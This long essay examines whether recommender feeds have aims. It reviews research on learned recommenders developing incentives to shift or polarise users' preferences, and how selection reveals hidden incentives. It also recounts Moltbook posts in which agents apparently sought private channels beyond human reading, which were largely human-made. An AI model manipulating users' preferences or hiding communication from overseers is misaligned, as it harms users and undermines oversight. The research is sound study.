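Formal tests avoid some of these arguments because they examine cause and effect rather than what software wants. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) introduces one such test and uses content recommendation as an example. In the example, the designers want a system that adapts posts to a user's interests but doesn't use polarising posts to make the user's clicks more predictable.

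The test requires three variables. *D* is the system's decision, *U* is the quantity it maximises, and *X* is something in the world that might affect *U*. Here, *D* is the plan for both periods, *U* is the number of clicks and *X* is the user's taste in the second period. The system has an "instrumental control incentive" on *X* if, under every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision *d* for which

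E[*U* with *X* as it would be after *d*] ≠ E[*U*]

where E is the average expected from the information available when the system decides. In words, keep the recommendations as they are, but give the user the taste they would have had after different recommendations. If the expected number of clicks changes, the system has an incentive to control the user's taste.

The planning ranker does best by showing B twice, which gets 1.2 clicks. If it showed B twice to a user whose taste was what it would have been after seeing A, it would get 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The two numbers differ, so the incentive exists. The short-sighted ranker maximises only first-period clicks, which the user's later taste can't affect, so it has no such incentive.

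Everitt and colleagues also proved that, if each arrow in a diagram stands for a causal effect, an incentive to control *X* is possible only when arrows lead from *D* to *X* and on to *U*. A recommender can't change the opinions a user had before it arrived, for example, so it can have no incentive to control them. But the incentive may be absent even when such a path exists. If B earned 0.5 the second time instead of 0.8, it would still change the user, but showing it twice would earn 0.9, so the planning ranker would choose A. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

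They proposed removing the incentive by having the company reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the original user, instead of the clicks the system receives. In the example, the model would predict 0.4 clicks for B in both periods, so B would lose.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) points out an obvious drawback of this. A person who becomes interested in politics for their own reasons would keep getting recommendations chosen for someone who isn't interested. Updating the model would solve that problem, but the company would then have to separate the changes in people's interests that its recommendations caused from all the others.

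### Would it choose differently if its choices had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a less obvious way the proposal can also fail. Companies usually train click models on past data. If the people in those data had already seen B, the model may have learned that B earns 0.8 clicks the second time. The planning ranker would then expect 1.2 clicks from B, just as before. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the model must predict the original user's clicks, and suggested training it on posts offered individually. Kenton's team, which included Everitt, objects that the diagram is the same however the company trains the model, so nobody can tell from it whether the system is safe.

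Their own test for agency is whether something would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

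In simplified symbols, let *m* be the rule that connects actions to their effects, and let π(*m*) be the policy that the system adopts when it has had a chance to learn *m*. The system is an agent if

π(*m*) ≠ π(*m*′)

for some other rule *m*′. The paper's example is a mouse on ice, with cheese to its right 90 per cent of the time and to its left otherwise. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with a probability of 75 per cent and slips the other way otherwise. Choosing right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the cheese is usually on the left instead and the mouse learns this, it will choose left.

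The test gives different results for recommenders depending on what one counts as the system. A ranker that no longer learns will go on showing B even if B stops changing users' tastes, so on its own it isn't an agent. But the planning ranker would learn to show A if the company retrained it on users whose tastes couldn't change. The ranker together with its training process is therefore an agent, and its choices respond to B's effect on the user's taste.

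The short-sighted ranker and its training process also form an agent, but a more limited one. Retraining would change its choice if B began to earn 0.6 clicks immediately, but not if only B's later effect changed. So it is reasonable to say that this system aims at immediate clicks, but wrong to say that it aims to change anybody.

Kenton's team draws the same distinction for thermostats. A thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. The thermostat and its designers together therefore meet the definition of an agent. People should be careful about saying that "the algorithm" has an aim, since the thing that adapts may include the engineers. The definition is also weak, because it does not require the system to understand what it is doing.

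### How testing can favour B

Designing every ranker to optimize only for immediate results may not prevent this kind of steering if the company then chooses among the rankers by their longer-term results.

Suppose a company trains ten short-sighted rankers. Nine estimate the clicks correctly and show A, while the tenth overestimates B's immediate appeal and shows B. The tenth gets the fewest clicks in the first period but the most over both periods, 1.2 against 1.0 for each of the others. If the company compares clicks over both periods, it will base the next version on the tenth. This can happen even though none of the ten planned ahead and even if nobody at the company knows why the winner did well.

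Retraining could then make the change permanent. Among users who have already seen B, B now gets 0.8 immediate clicks, compared with 0.5 for A. A new ranker trained on those users' data to optimize only for immediate clicks would correctly show B.

A company might run longer tests for good reasons, such as catching clickbait that people enjoy at first but resent a month later. But a longer test also gives a change in users' tastes more time to improve the test's results.

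Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selection could have this effect on learning software. They call an incentive "hidden" when a learner behaves as if the incentive weren't there, and they wanted to know what would reveal it. Their method of selection, population-based training, runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent and makes small random changes to the settings that control how the copies learn.

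In one experiment, each learner repeatedly played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table shows the learner's reward in each round.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, so a short-sighted learner should defect. But over many rounds, always cooperating earns 0 per round and always defecting earns −0.5. Cooperating is like showing B, since both give up some reward now and improve the situation later.

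The researchers set the learners to count only the current round's reward. Without selection, the learners almost always defected, as intended. With selection from a large population, they often cooperated, even when selection took place after every round, which should have left no time for a long-term benefit to show. The researchers suggest this happens because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too. Its reward is then 0, while a habitual defector gets −0.5, so selection copies the cooperator.

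Selection wasn't always necessary. In three of five runs without it, a common method called Q-learning kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, although the researchers had again set the discount factor to zero so that it would ignore future rewards. So an engineer can't guarantee short-sighted behaviour with that setting alone.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. They assumed that showing people a type of article always increases their interest in it, and that people use the service more when they like the top article and less when they don't. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by predicting better or by changing its audience. Its accuracy can improve even if nobody's taste changes, if the people whose clicks are hard to predict leave.

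Selection among 20 recommenders improved accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. At equal accuracy, the recommenders trained with selection had changed their users more than the others had when accuracy was above about 60 per cent, and less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly capable systems benefited from the incentive.

These results show that selection can bring out an incentive that the designers thought they had removed. They don't show how often this happens at companies, where people usually compare a few versions of a feed and may reject one for reasons other than its score. The news simulation also assumed that recommendations change users, so it could only test whether selection would increase the change.

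The researchers tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that a learner that changes its environment doesn't benefit from the change. It greatly reduced cooperation in the game but didn't work well in the news simulation. In an ordinary A/B test, by contrast, each person sees the same version of a feed throughout, so a version that changes its users keeps them long enough to benefit.

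### Simulated users

Other researchers have simulated recommenders designed to plan ahead. Most use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over time.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) simulated a recommender that offered each user 30 political articles in a row, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It trained on five kinds of user. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two kinds. The researchers assumed that an article from the opposing side makes people more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75 per cent chance.

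The recommender learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it inferred which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and did the reverse with right-wing users. In the second half, it showed the now more partisan users articles they agreed with. It used the same strategy on partisan users who were not in its training data, but not on centrists, whom its recommendations couldn't polarise.

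This could increase total clicks. Showing a right-wing article to the strong left user loses an average of 0.3 clicks at first (0.4 minus 0.1). If 15 left-wing articles are still to come, raising the user's chance of clicking on each of them by two percentage points is enough to make up for that loss.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same learning process wouldn't have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. The planning ranker in the two-period example meets this definition, because it would show A in that world.

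The result depends heavily on the assumption about polarisation, which greatly simplifies a real experiment where exposure to opposing views made some social media users more partisan. The simulation also uses a learning method proven to find the best strategy eventually. It therefore shows that tampering is a good strategy in the simulated world, but it is weaker evidence about whether a real system would discover that strategy among millions of posts.

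A much simpler recommender, which chose at random for ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best, got about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming, because the more complex software tampered with users even though doing so brought few extra clicks. But the result is also good news for a company that wants to avoid tampering, since in this simulation it would lose few clicks by using the simpler system.

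Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, made different assumptions and got a similar result. Their simulated users' preferences were points on a circle, and most users started near the same point. Users whose preferences lay in either of two regions of the circle chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users also adjusted their preferences towards what they expected the recommender to offer, a rule the researchers adapted from an economic theory.

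The researchers scored the items that users chose against three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The table gives the average totals for 1,000 simulated sessions.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By original preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
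|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A company that measured only engagement would choose the long-term recommender, which scored 7.49. Its users were satisfied because their preferences had shifted, but by their original preferences, the items they ended up with had slightly negative value.

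The short-sighted recommender also shifted preferences, though less. So avoiding long-term planning removes one incentive to change people's preferences but doesn't prevent the change. Adding the penalty kept the long-term recommender much closer to what users had originally liked, but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent.

Whether a recommender should be penalized for every such shift is debatable. Someone who came to love opera through a recommender would count as having shifted, and random recommendations are a strange standard for how a person would naturally develop. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will flag some harmless changes. They don't claim to know which changes are good, so they treat a flag as a reason to investigate.

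A real company can't look up its users' preferences, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from simulated clicks. The model overestimated the long-term recommender's combined score, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33, but still ranked that recommender well below the penalised version. The researchers acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that real users are more complicated.

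### What is known about real platforms

Some large platforms have used long-term rewards in at least part of their systems. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues described long-term optimisation as a growing trend and cited work at YouTube and Meta that had improved real-world performance. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that Facebook had begun to integrate reinforcement learning, but one of the two Facebook papers they cite is about how often to deliver a product to people, not which posts to show them. These accounts are several years old, and neither establishes how YouTube or Meta ranks its main feed today.

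X's ranking formula, as published in August 2026, is short-sighted in the sense used here. It adds up a viewer's predicted reactions to the current post and has no known term for what the viewer will like next month. But some of those reactions have lasting effects. When a post persuades somebody to follow its author, the formula counts the follow immediately, and the author's later posts become candidates for that person's feed. If X's staff kept whichever weights brought people back most often, their choices could also favour changes in users that the formula doesn't measure.

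Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers had yet to measure how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X has since shown that switching on the platform's algorithmic feed can shift some political opinions, apparently by leading people to follow conservative activists. In the terms of the two-period example, this shows that B can change the user, but not that the software chose B because of the change. A short-sighted ranker that showed activists' posts because people replied to them could have had the same effect.

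Comparing two feeds at one moment can't settle the matter either. A recommender might show a post that earns few clicks because the post will change the user, but it might also accept the same short-term loss of clicks to learn what the user likes, as the simulated political recommender did at the start of each session.

A company could run a better test by training two versions of its recommender. One would learn from data in which each user stays with the same recommender for months. The other would learn from data in which users move between recommenders every day, so that a recommender that changes a user's taste seldom gets the later clicks. If the first version more often showed new users items that got few clicks at first and more after repeated exposure, the company would have evidence that its training rewards changing people's tastes. It would still need to rule out that the first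 version had simply learned more about each user, which it could perhaps do by asking users at the start and end what they wanted to see. Outside researchers can't run this test with a browser extension, because it requires control over how the platform trains its recommender.

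## Whose aims does a feed serve, and who gets the blame?

A feed serves the aims of several groups, including the company's owner and staff, advertisers, creators and other users. Occasionally someone in these groups decides that people should see a particular post, but more often they set a goal, buy an advertisement or choose whom to follow, and the software selects posts accordingly. Saying "the algorithm did it" can therefore hide somebody's decision, but it can also describe a result that nobody chose. In experiments, people are usually less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, but they don't necessarily excuse the company.

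### An owner who wanted more views

In February 2023 Elon Musk and President Joe Biden both tweeted support for the Philadelphia Eagles in the Super Bowl. Biden's tweet got nearly 29 million impressions and Musk's about 9.1 million. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which drew on internal documents and people familiar with the events, Musk flew back to California that night to demand an explanation. His deputies told the engineers that they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix the problem. By Monday afternoon, Twitter was multiplying the scores of Musk's tweets by 1,000 and had exempted him from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed. Users who opened the app found a dozen or more of his posts.

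Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'*). He said that six months of figures for his likes and views showed no abnormal boost, and that a bug had briefly made replies as prominent as ordinary tweets. The reporters stood by their story. Such a bug could have filled feeds with Musk's replies, but six months of figures are a poor test of a boost that, according to Platformer, Twitter had already reduced by Tuesday. If Platformer is right, users who said that week that the algorithm wanted them to see Musk were wrong only in attributing that aim to the algorithm instead of to people at Twitter.

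Another dispute began when Twitter published some of its ranking code at the end of March. The code labelled tweets according to whether the author was Musk, a "power user", a Democrat or a Republican. Semafor reported that an engineering manager said the Musk label was "only for stats tracking purposes". Executives said Twitter had used the party labels to check whether it promoted some groups more than others. Musk said he hadn't known about the Musk label, and ordered the removal of the party labels. Business Insider reported that another manager said the categories were about ten years old, which seems unlikely for the Musk label. The technology executive Anil Dash told Fortune (2023) that the explanation for the labels was probably boring.

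However, a label can affect a feed without adding to a post's score. CSMaP points out that the code sent the figures about Musk to Twitter's system for testing changes, which had historically helped staff decide what to launch. Suppose two versions of the feed get equal engagement, but one reduces Musk's views by 5 per cent. Engineers who fear for their jobs would launch the other one. After many such tests, the feed could favour Musk even if no line of code promoted him. Nobody has shown that this happened, but collecting the figures "only for stats" does not rule it out.

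Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research argues that Musk no longer needs to give programmers such instructions, because X's model has learned that anger holds people's attention. He thinks this favours right-wing populists and so gives the platform the slant Musk wants. If he is right, an owner could get the feed he wanted by leaving the software alone, and outsiders would struggle to tell him from an owner who didn't care about the slant.

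### Videos chosen by hand

TikTok's staff have also promoted particular videos, a practice they call "heating". Gizmodo's *Behind the Scenes, TikTok Employees Are Pulling the Strings of Virality* summarises a Forbes investigation based on internal documents and accounts from six current and former employees of TikTok or its parent company, ByteDance. Staff could push a video into people's For You feeds until it reached a certain number of views. They mainly did this to win over influencers and brands that TikTok hoped to work with. A policy document also allowed staff to promote diverse content, important information and relevant videos that the recommender system had missed.

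According to one internal document, heated videos accounted for 1 to 2 per cent of daily views. TikTok told Gizmodo that they made up about 0.002 per cent of videos in For You feeds. Both figures could be right if one counts views and the other counts videos. A heated video would then get 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average one. This is a rough estimate, because TikTok's figure seems to cover only the United States.

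Some TikTok employees broke company policy by heating (manually boosting) their own videos or those of their spouses, and one account gained more than 3 million views this way. TikTok didn't label heated videos, so a creator who lost viewers to one would have seen only that their own video did worse. A viewer who felt that somebody had chosen a video for them might have been partly right, because an employee could have chosen it, but without knowing anything about the viewer.

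### Recommenders as traps

Most engineers build software to pick posts or songs instead of choosing each one themselves. They design it to serve a goal, which may be to keep people using the service. *Captivating algorithms* (Seaver, 2018) draws on fieldwork among developers of music recommenders in the United States between 2011 and 2016. One of them, whom Seaver calls Mike, was chief scientist at a personalised radio company and said his job was to make sure that the music was "awesome". But he also said, "In the beginning, I'm just trying to get you hooked." The company knew little about new listeners, so it played them hits to bring them back.

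Recommender systems didn't start out this way. In the 1990s researchers built them to help people find things in large collections, and later judged them mainly by how well they predicted users' ratings. The standard measure was root mean square error:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

In 2009 Netflix paid $1 million to a team that had reduced this error by 10 per cent, but it never used the winning algorithm. The algorithm was unwieldy, and Netflix was moving from posting DVDs to streaming, a business that needed subscribers to keep watching. Researchers had also found that people rated the same film differently on different days, and that beyond a certain point more accurate predictions didn't make users more satisfied.

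Product teams turned to what Seaver calls "captivation metrics", such as visit length or the number of daily users, and treated continued use as a sign of satisfaction. Developers who wanted to help users and managers who wanted to retain them could then work towards the same metrics. But these metrics don't show whether people stay because they are enjoying themselves or because they can't stop.

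Seaver compares recommender systems to animal traps. In 1900 the ethnologist Otis Mason described a trap as an invention that induces animals to capture themselves. To build one, a hunter has to understand what the animal likes and how it behaves. The trap then works in the hunter's absence, as though his thoughts were "locked up in its parts".

A fish basket serves the aim of the hunter who made it. He wants fish, but he needn't know that any particular fish exists, and the basket catches nothing unless a fish goes after the bait. Similarly, Mike wanted listeners to come back, but he didn't decide which song a particular listener would hear. A user who senses a purpose behind a recommendation may therefore be right, even though the purpose belongs to the people who built the system and isn't about that user in particular. Seaver adds that the traps are themselves shaped by wider forces,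 including the concerns of the venture capitalists who fund the companies. A single engineer who disliked the goal would therefore find it hard to change.

The comparison to a trap works less well for effects that nobody planned. A hunter knows why his trap works, but a company that selects feeds by testing may not know why the one it chose did best. Calling a recommender a trap also doesn't show that it harms people. Seaver thinks the usual distinction between persuading and coercing is too sharp, and that traps can provide for those they hold as well as confine them.

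### Advertisers, creators and friends

Advertisers' aims can shape a feed in ways that the advertisers may not have intended. *Recommender Systems and Algorithmic Hate* (Smith, Jayne and Burke, 2022) cites a lawsuit that Facebook settled with the US Department of Justice in June 2022. The lawsuit concerned a tool that allowed discrimination by race and sex by showing housing advertisements to a "lookalike audience", meaning people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. If a landlord wanted more tenants like the current ones, and those were mostly white, the tool could exclude black families without the landlord asking for it.

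Twitter let creators who wanted more reach pay for it. According to CSMaP, the 2023 code could double the score of a paying subscriber's tweets for people who didn't follow the subscriber and quadruple it for followers. A reader who saw such a tweet near the top of the feed might have thought it was popular or that the algorithm liked it, when its author had paid for an advantage.

Other users influence a feed through what they share and whom they block. Twitter's engineers suggested that Musk's reach might have fallen because so many people had blocked or muted him. In *Who Do We Blame for the Filter Bubble?*, Hosanagar and Miller discuss a larger example, a 2015 study in which Facebook's own researchers examined 10.1 million American users who had stated their politics. The table shows the proportion of news stories that came from the other political side at each stage.

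| Stage | Liberal users | Conservative users |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by a random group of Facebook users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the News Feed | 22% | 34% |
| Clicked on by the user | 21% | 30% |

Facebook's ranking lowered the share of opposing political news by only one or two percentage points, while users' choice of friends lowered it by 21 points for liberals and 5 for conservatives. For conservatives, the choice of what to click mattered nearly as much as the choice of friends. Facebook had an interest in this result, but Hosanagar and Miller also cite independent research on web browsing, which found that automated news aggregators showed people less one-sided news than the sites they visited directly.

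Hosanagar and Miller propose dividing responsibility for a system's results among its mathematics, its data and the people who use it. In the Facebook study, friends' stories are the data, the ranking is the mathematics, and users choose what to click. Hosanagar and Miller argue that blaming "algorithms" can hide the most important of these factors, though they don't think this absolves Facebook.

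The factors also affect one another. On a Chilean service for Twitter users, researchers tested an algorithm designed to recommend more politically varied accounts. Its recommendations were more varied, but users accepted fewer of them than they did from an algorithm that suggested similar people. The data can also result from earlier recommendations. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, X's algorithm seems to have led people to follow conservative activists. A study like Facebook's would count those activists' posts as the result of users' own choices.

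Knowing exactly how much each cause contributes wouldn't settle who is to blame. Friends may do the most to narrow the news a person sees, but Facebook, unlike any of them, can see the whole feed and change how it works.

### "The algorithm did it"

Smith and colleagues object to the phrase "the algorithm" because it makes a collection of algorithms, policies and procedures sound like one thing. Real Life's *Magic Numbers*, an essay on TikTok's spiritual videos, argues that treating the algorithm as a god protects companies from questions about privacy, design and the advertisers they serve. The same applies to less mystical language. In 2022, before he owned Twitter, Musk told its users that they were "being manipulated by the algorithm". About nine months later, amid complaints that his own posts dominated the feed, he promised adjustments to "the uh .… 'algorithm'".

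On the other hand, "the algorithm" refers to something real that no one person designed or fully understands. Mike's company used "dozens and dozens" of smaller algorithms, each responding to a different signal, and he managed teams of teams. According to Platformer, ranking systems use so many signals that it is almost impossible for anyone to say accurately who sees what. A user who blames "the algorithm" may be rightly admitting that they don't know which part of the system or which employee was responsible.

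The Super Bowl episode supports both sides, because it shows that people can control a feed without completely understanding it. About 80 people worked through the night, testing explanations for Musk's low numbers. Besides the blocks and mutes, they suspected technical faults, since by some internal estimates the software was showing his tweets only about half as often as it should. If the owner and his engineers couldn't easily tell why a tweet had done badly, nobody can expect an ordinary user to. Yet, by Platformer's account, they needed less than a day to override the result.

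### Less outrage at an algorithm

Critics worry that people will be less angry about a harmful decision if they think an algorithm made it. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested this in eight studies about hiring, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In one, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because women's applications were rated lower in screening. Half read that a human-resources specialist did the screening, and half that a self-learning algorithm did. Average outrage, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 73 for the person and 61 for the algorithm. Participants also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, which statistically accounted for the difference in outrage.

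Among 155 Norwegian technology workers, those who said they knew most about AI showed the largest difference between their outrage at the person and their outrage at the algorithm.

But outrage at a decision is different from outrage at the company. In another study, before participants heard about any discrimination, they were angrier with the company that used an algorithm than with the one that used a person (24 against 11). Learning about the discrimination increased their anger less when the company used an algorithm, and they ended up about equally angry with both companies (65 and 60, not a statistically significant difference). In a different study, though, people judged the company slightly less harshly when it used an algorithm, and in the last of the eight studies they were less likely to hold it legally liable.

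Who had written the software also mattered. The table shows average ratings on a 1-to-7 scale from a study of 783 people.

| Who or what discriminated | Perceived prejudice | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| An algorithm from a company known for sexism | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| An algorithm, with no details of its makers | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| An algorithm from a company known for treating women equally | 3.79 | 4.96 |

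When participants knew that the programmers' company was sexist, they were as outraged by the algorithm as by a person. Similarly, people who distrust a platform's owner may judge its feed's ranking as though the owner had chosen each post, while people who know nothing about the owner may be more forgiving.

In another of the studies, Bigman and colleagues described the same software to some people as like a human with tastes and opinions, and to others as a tool that calculates. The first group thought the software was more prejudiced than the second group did, but they were no more outraged. Talking about an algorithm as if it were a person may therefore make people more likely to attribute bad motives to it without making them angrier.

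These results don't apply directly to feeds. Participants knew that discrimination had taken place and what had caused it, but people looking at a feed rarely know either. Participants were also reading about harm to strangers, whereas a creator who loses half their views is harmed personally. And a human recruiter is an obvious alternative to a hiring algorithm, but nobody could sort millions of posts by hand for each viewer.

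Even the basic finding about prejudice is disputed. In *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) report four studies, with 1,252 participants in total, in which people thought algorithms were more motivated by sexism than a person who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so a difference between rival research groups can't explain the conflict.

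### Blaming the platform

Some users who think software made a mistake still blame the company. In *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit*, Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues interviewed 24 people from marginalised groups, mostly from ethnic minorities and many of them gay, bisexual or transgender. "Platform spirit" is DeVito's term for a user's understanding of what a platform is for and what it is supposed to do. Users infer it from what the company says and does and from how the platform's features work. It is broader than a folk theory about, say, how the platform removes posts.

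One participant, a transgender man, posted photographs of his chest surgery on Facebook, which removed them as nudity even though its rules allow such pictures. He thought the software couldn't tell the difference, and accepted that people couldn't check every post. But he concluded that "something's obviously not working", and his opinion of Facebook fell. Another participant, who is nonbinary, thought Instagram should have let users display their pronouns much sooner, and said it did nothing about people who used the feature for abuse, even when users reported them. This participant concluded that the company's support was "performative".

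Both participants judged the company by comparing its promises with its behaviour. The man didn't need to believe that anyone at Facebook wanted to remove his photographs, while the other participant questioned the company's sincerity. A low opinion of a platform influenced how people explained later removals, and those explanations lowered their opinion further. This could lead people to see bias in an ordinary error, but it could also help them notice a pattern that the company has missed. Mayworm and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms use such theories to find faults in their systems.

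All 24 participants thought that social media platforms were biased against marginalised users. That isn't surprising, because the researchers recruited people who had lost a post or an account in the past year and disagreed with the reason. The interviews also concerned removals more than ranking. People can compare a removal with a published rule, but they have no such rule to cite when a post ranks low. Users may therefore find it easier to hold a company responsible for removing a post than for showing it to too few people.

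## What does this record teach about judging groups of interacting AI systems?

People also form folk theories about chatbots and AI agents. An agent is a language model that can use tools and take a series of actions with little supervision. When agents with different owners share a forum, nobody designed the group as a whole, and observers explain its behavior much as users explain a feed. The same three questions apply to their explanations: do they predict well, identify the right cause, and attribute the aim to the right source? However, the case that most resembles a feed involves a single AI service.

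### Did Anthropic make Claude worse on purpose?

In August 2025 many users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, complained that its answers had got worse. Some speculated that Anthropic was throttling the service or had quietly changed its models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. In a status report on 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), the company confirmed two faults but denied ever reducing quality intentionally.

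A longer postmortem followed on 17 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the three faults that the postmortem described. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. Another, a misconfiguration, corrupted some output, which could contain odd characters or broken code. The third, a compiler bug, disrupted how the software picked the most likely next pieces of text.

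Users were therefore right that Claude had got worse, and Anthropic's own checks had missed it. Even in the worst hour, though, the routing fault affected only 16 per cent of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, so two users could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. If Anthropic's account is correct, the theory of deliberate throttling is wrong about both the cause and the intent. Outsiders can't fully check that account, and the company had an obvious interest in denying the accusation. But it gave dates and technical details, and admitted embarrassing failures.

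Users had made the same complaint in 2024. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded an identical model file that never changed (quoted in Willison, 2024). The 2025 bugs show that an unchanged file doesn't disprove the complaint, because faults in the surrounding software can still spoil the answers.

When complaints returned in spring 2026, users were partly right to suspect a deliberate change. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported users' claims that Anthropic had "nerfed" Claude to save money or to free computing power for Mythos, a stronger model it was testing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in the company's products. In one, on 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium. Staff had found in tests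 that this made results slightly worse but much faster, and the company told users about it through a message in the product. The other two were a bug that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning and an instruction to write more briefly, which turned out to make its code worse.

Anthropic said it made the March decision to cut long delays, and denied that the reason was a shortage of computing power or the needs of Mythos. Less reasoning saves both time and computing power, so users couldn't infer the motive from the answers. The company also repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models. That can be true of the models even if a default setting makes the product worse, much as a platform can deny shadowbanning by defining the word narrowly.

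Most of these users blamed the company. People with less experience may be more likely to blame the model itself. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro in which people who had a computing background or used language models heavily treated a nonsensical answer as an error, while novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord. Participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) also disagreed about whether the model, its designers or they themselves were responsible for manipulative replies.

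### A forum for machines

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a forum like Reddit on which AI agents post, comment and vote. Some of the early posts alarmed people. Agents discussed a language that humans couldn't follow, and a manifesto headed "total purge" called humans a "plague", according to Futurism. Elon Musk called this the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy shared a post that called for private spaces where agents could write to each other without humans reading their messages. He was impressed, but told his followers that he didn't know whether this was the start of a coordinated "skynet", the hostile machine network of the *Terminator* films (Fortune, 2026).

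A person pretending to be a bot wrote the post that Karpathy shared, as MIT Technology Review discovered and Business Today (2026) reported. This was easy to do because a flaw in the site let people post as any agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study of the forum's first two weeks, describes this flaw and recounts how security researchers found the site's database open to anyone. The database showed about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents.

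Even a post that an agent did write had human influences. The owner describes the agent's personality in a file. The software then wakes the agent every four hours or more to read the forum and decide whether to post. Li used this rhythm to estimate how many agents ran by themselves, by calculating how irregular the gaps between each account's posts were:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

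The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. It is about 0.2 for gaps of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours, and 1.3 for gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. Li treated accounts with values below 0.5 as autonomous and took values above 1 as a sign that a person was prompting the agent. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were below 0.5, 54.8 per cent were above 1 and the rest were in between.

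Li then looked for the first posts on six themes that had gone viral, including consciousness, hostility to humans and a joke religion called Crustafarianism. None came from a clearly autonomous account. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Li could not classify the first poster's timing for two of the six. The account behind the first anti-human post had a value of 0.88, which is in the uncertain range. An unprompted agent would have a value of about 0.89 if it woke every four hours and posted on a random fifth of those occasions.

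Two other findings suggest that people were behind the hostility. After the site shut down for 44 hours and owners had to log their agents in again, the share of anti-human posts fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, analysed 232,000 posts from the first 12 days and found that anger was the main emotion in only 63 of them. This measure would miss a calmly worded hostile plan, but the count is too low for a forum full of angry agents.

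The claim "The agents want to be free of us" therefore predicted the forum's behaviour poorly. It also attributed to the agents an aim that, in at least some cases, belonged to the people who had written or prompted the posts. Other themes could arise without anyone intending them. The phrase "my human", which sounded like a sign of a shared culture, appeared in instructions that the site gave to agents. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that Claude models, which ran many of the agents, tend to drift towards talk of consciousness when they converse with each other. This tendency comes from training and could fill a forum with such talk without any agent planning it.

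The clearest coordination on Moltbook probably came from people too. Four accounts produced 32 per cent of all comments in Li's initial data, almost all on one day. When more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes this to a single operator running a script, although the comments were more varied than one would expect from a script.

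### What the sceptics missed

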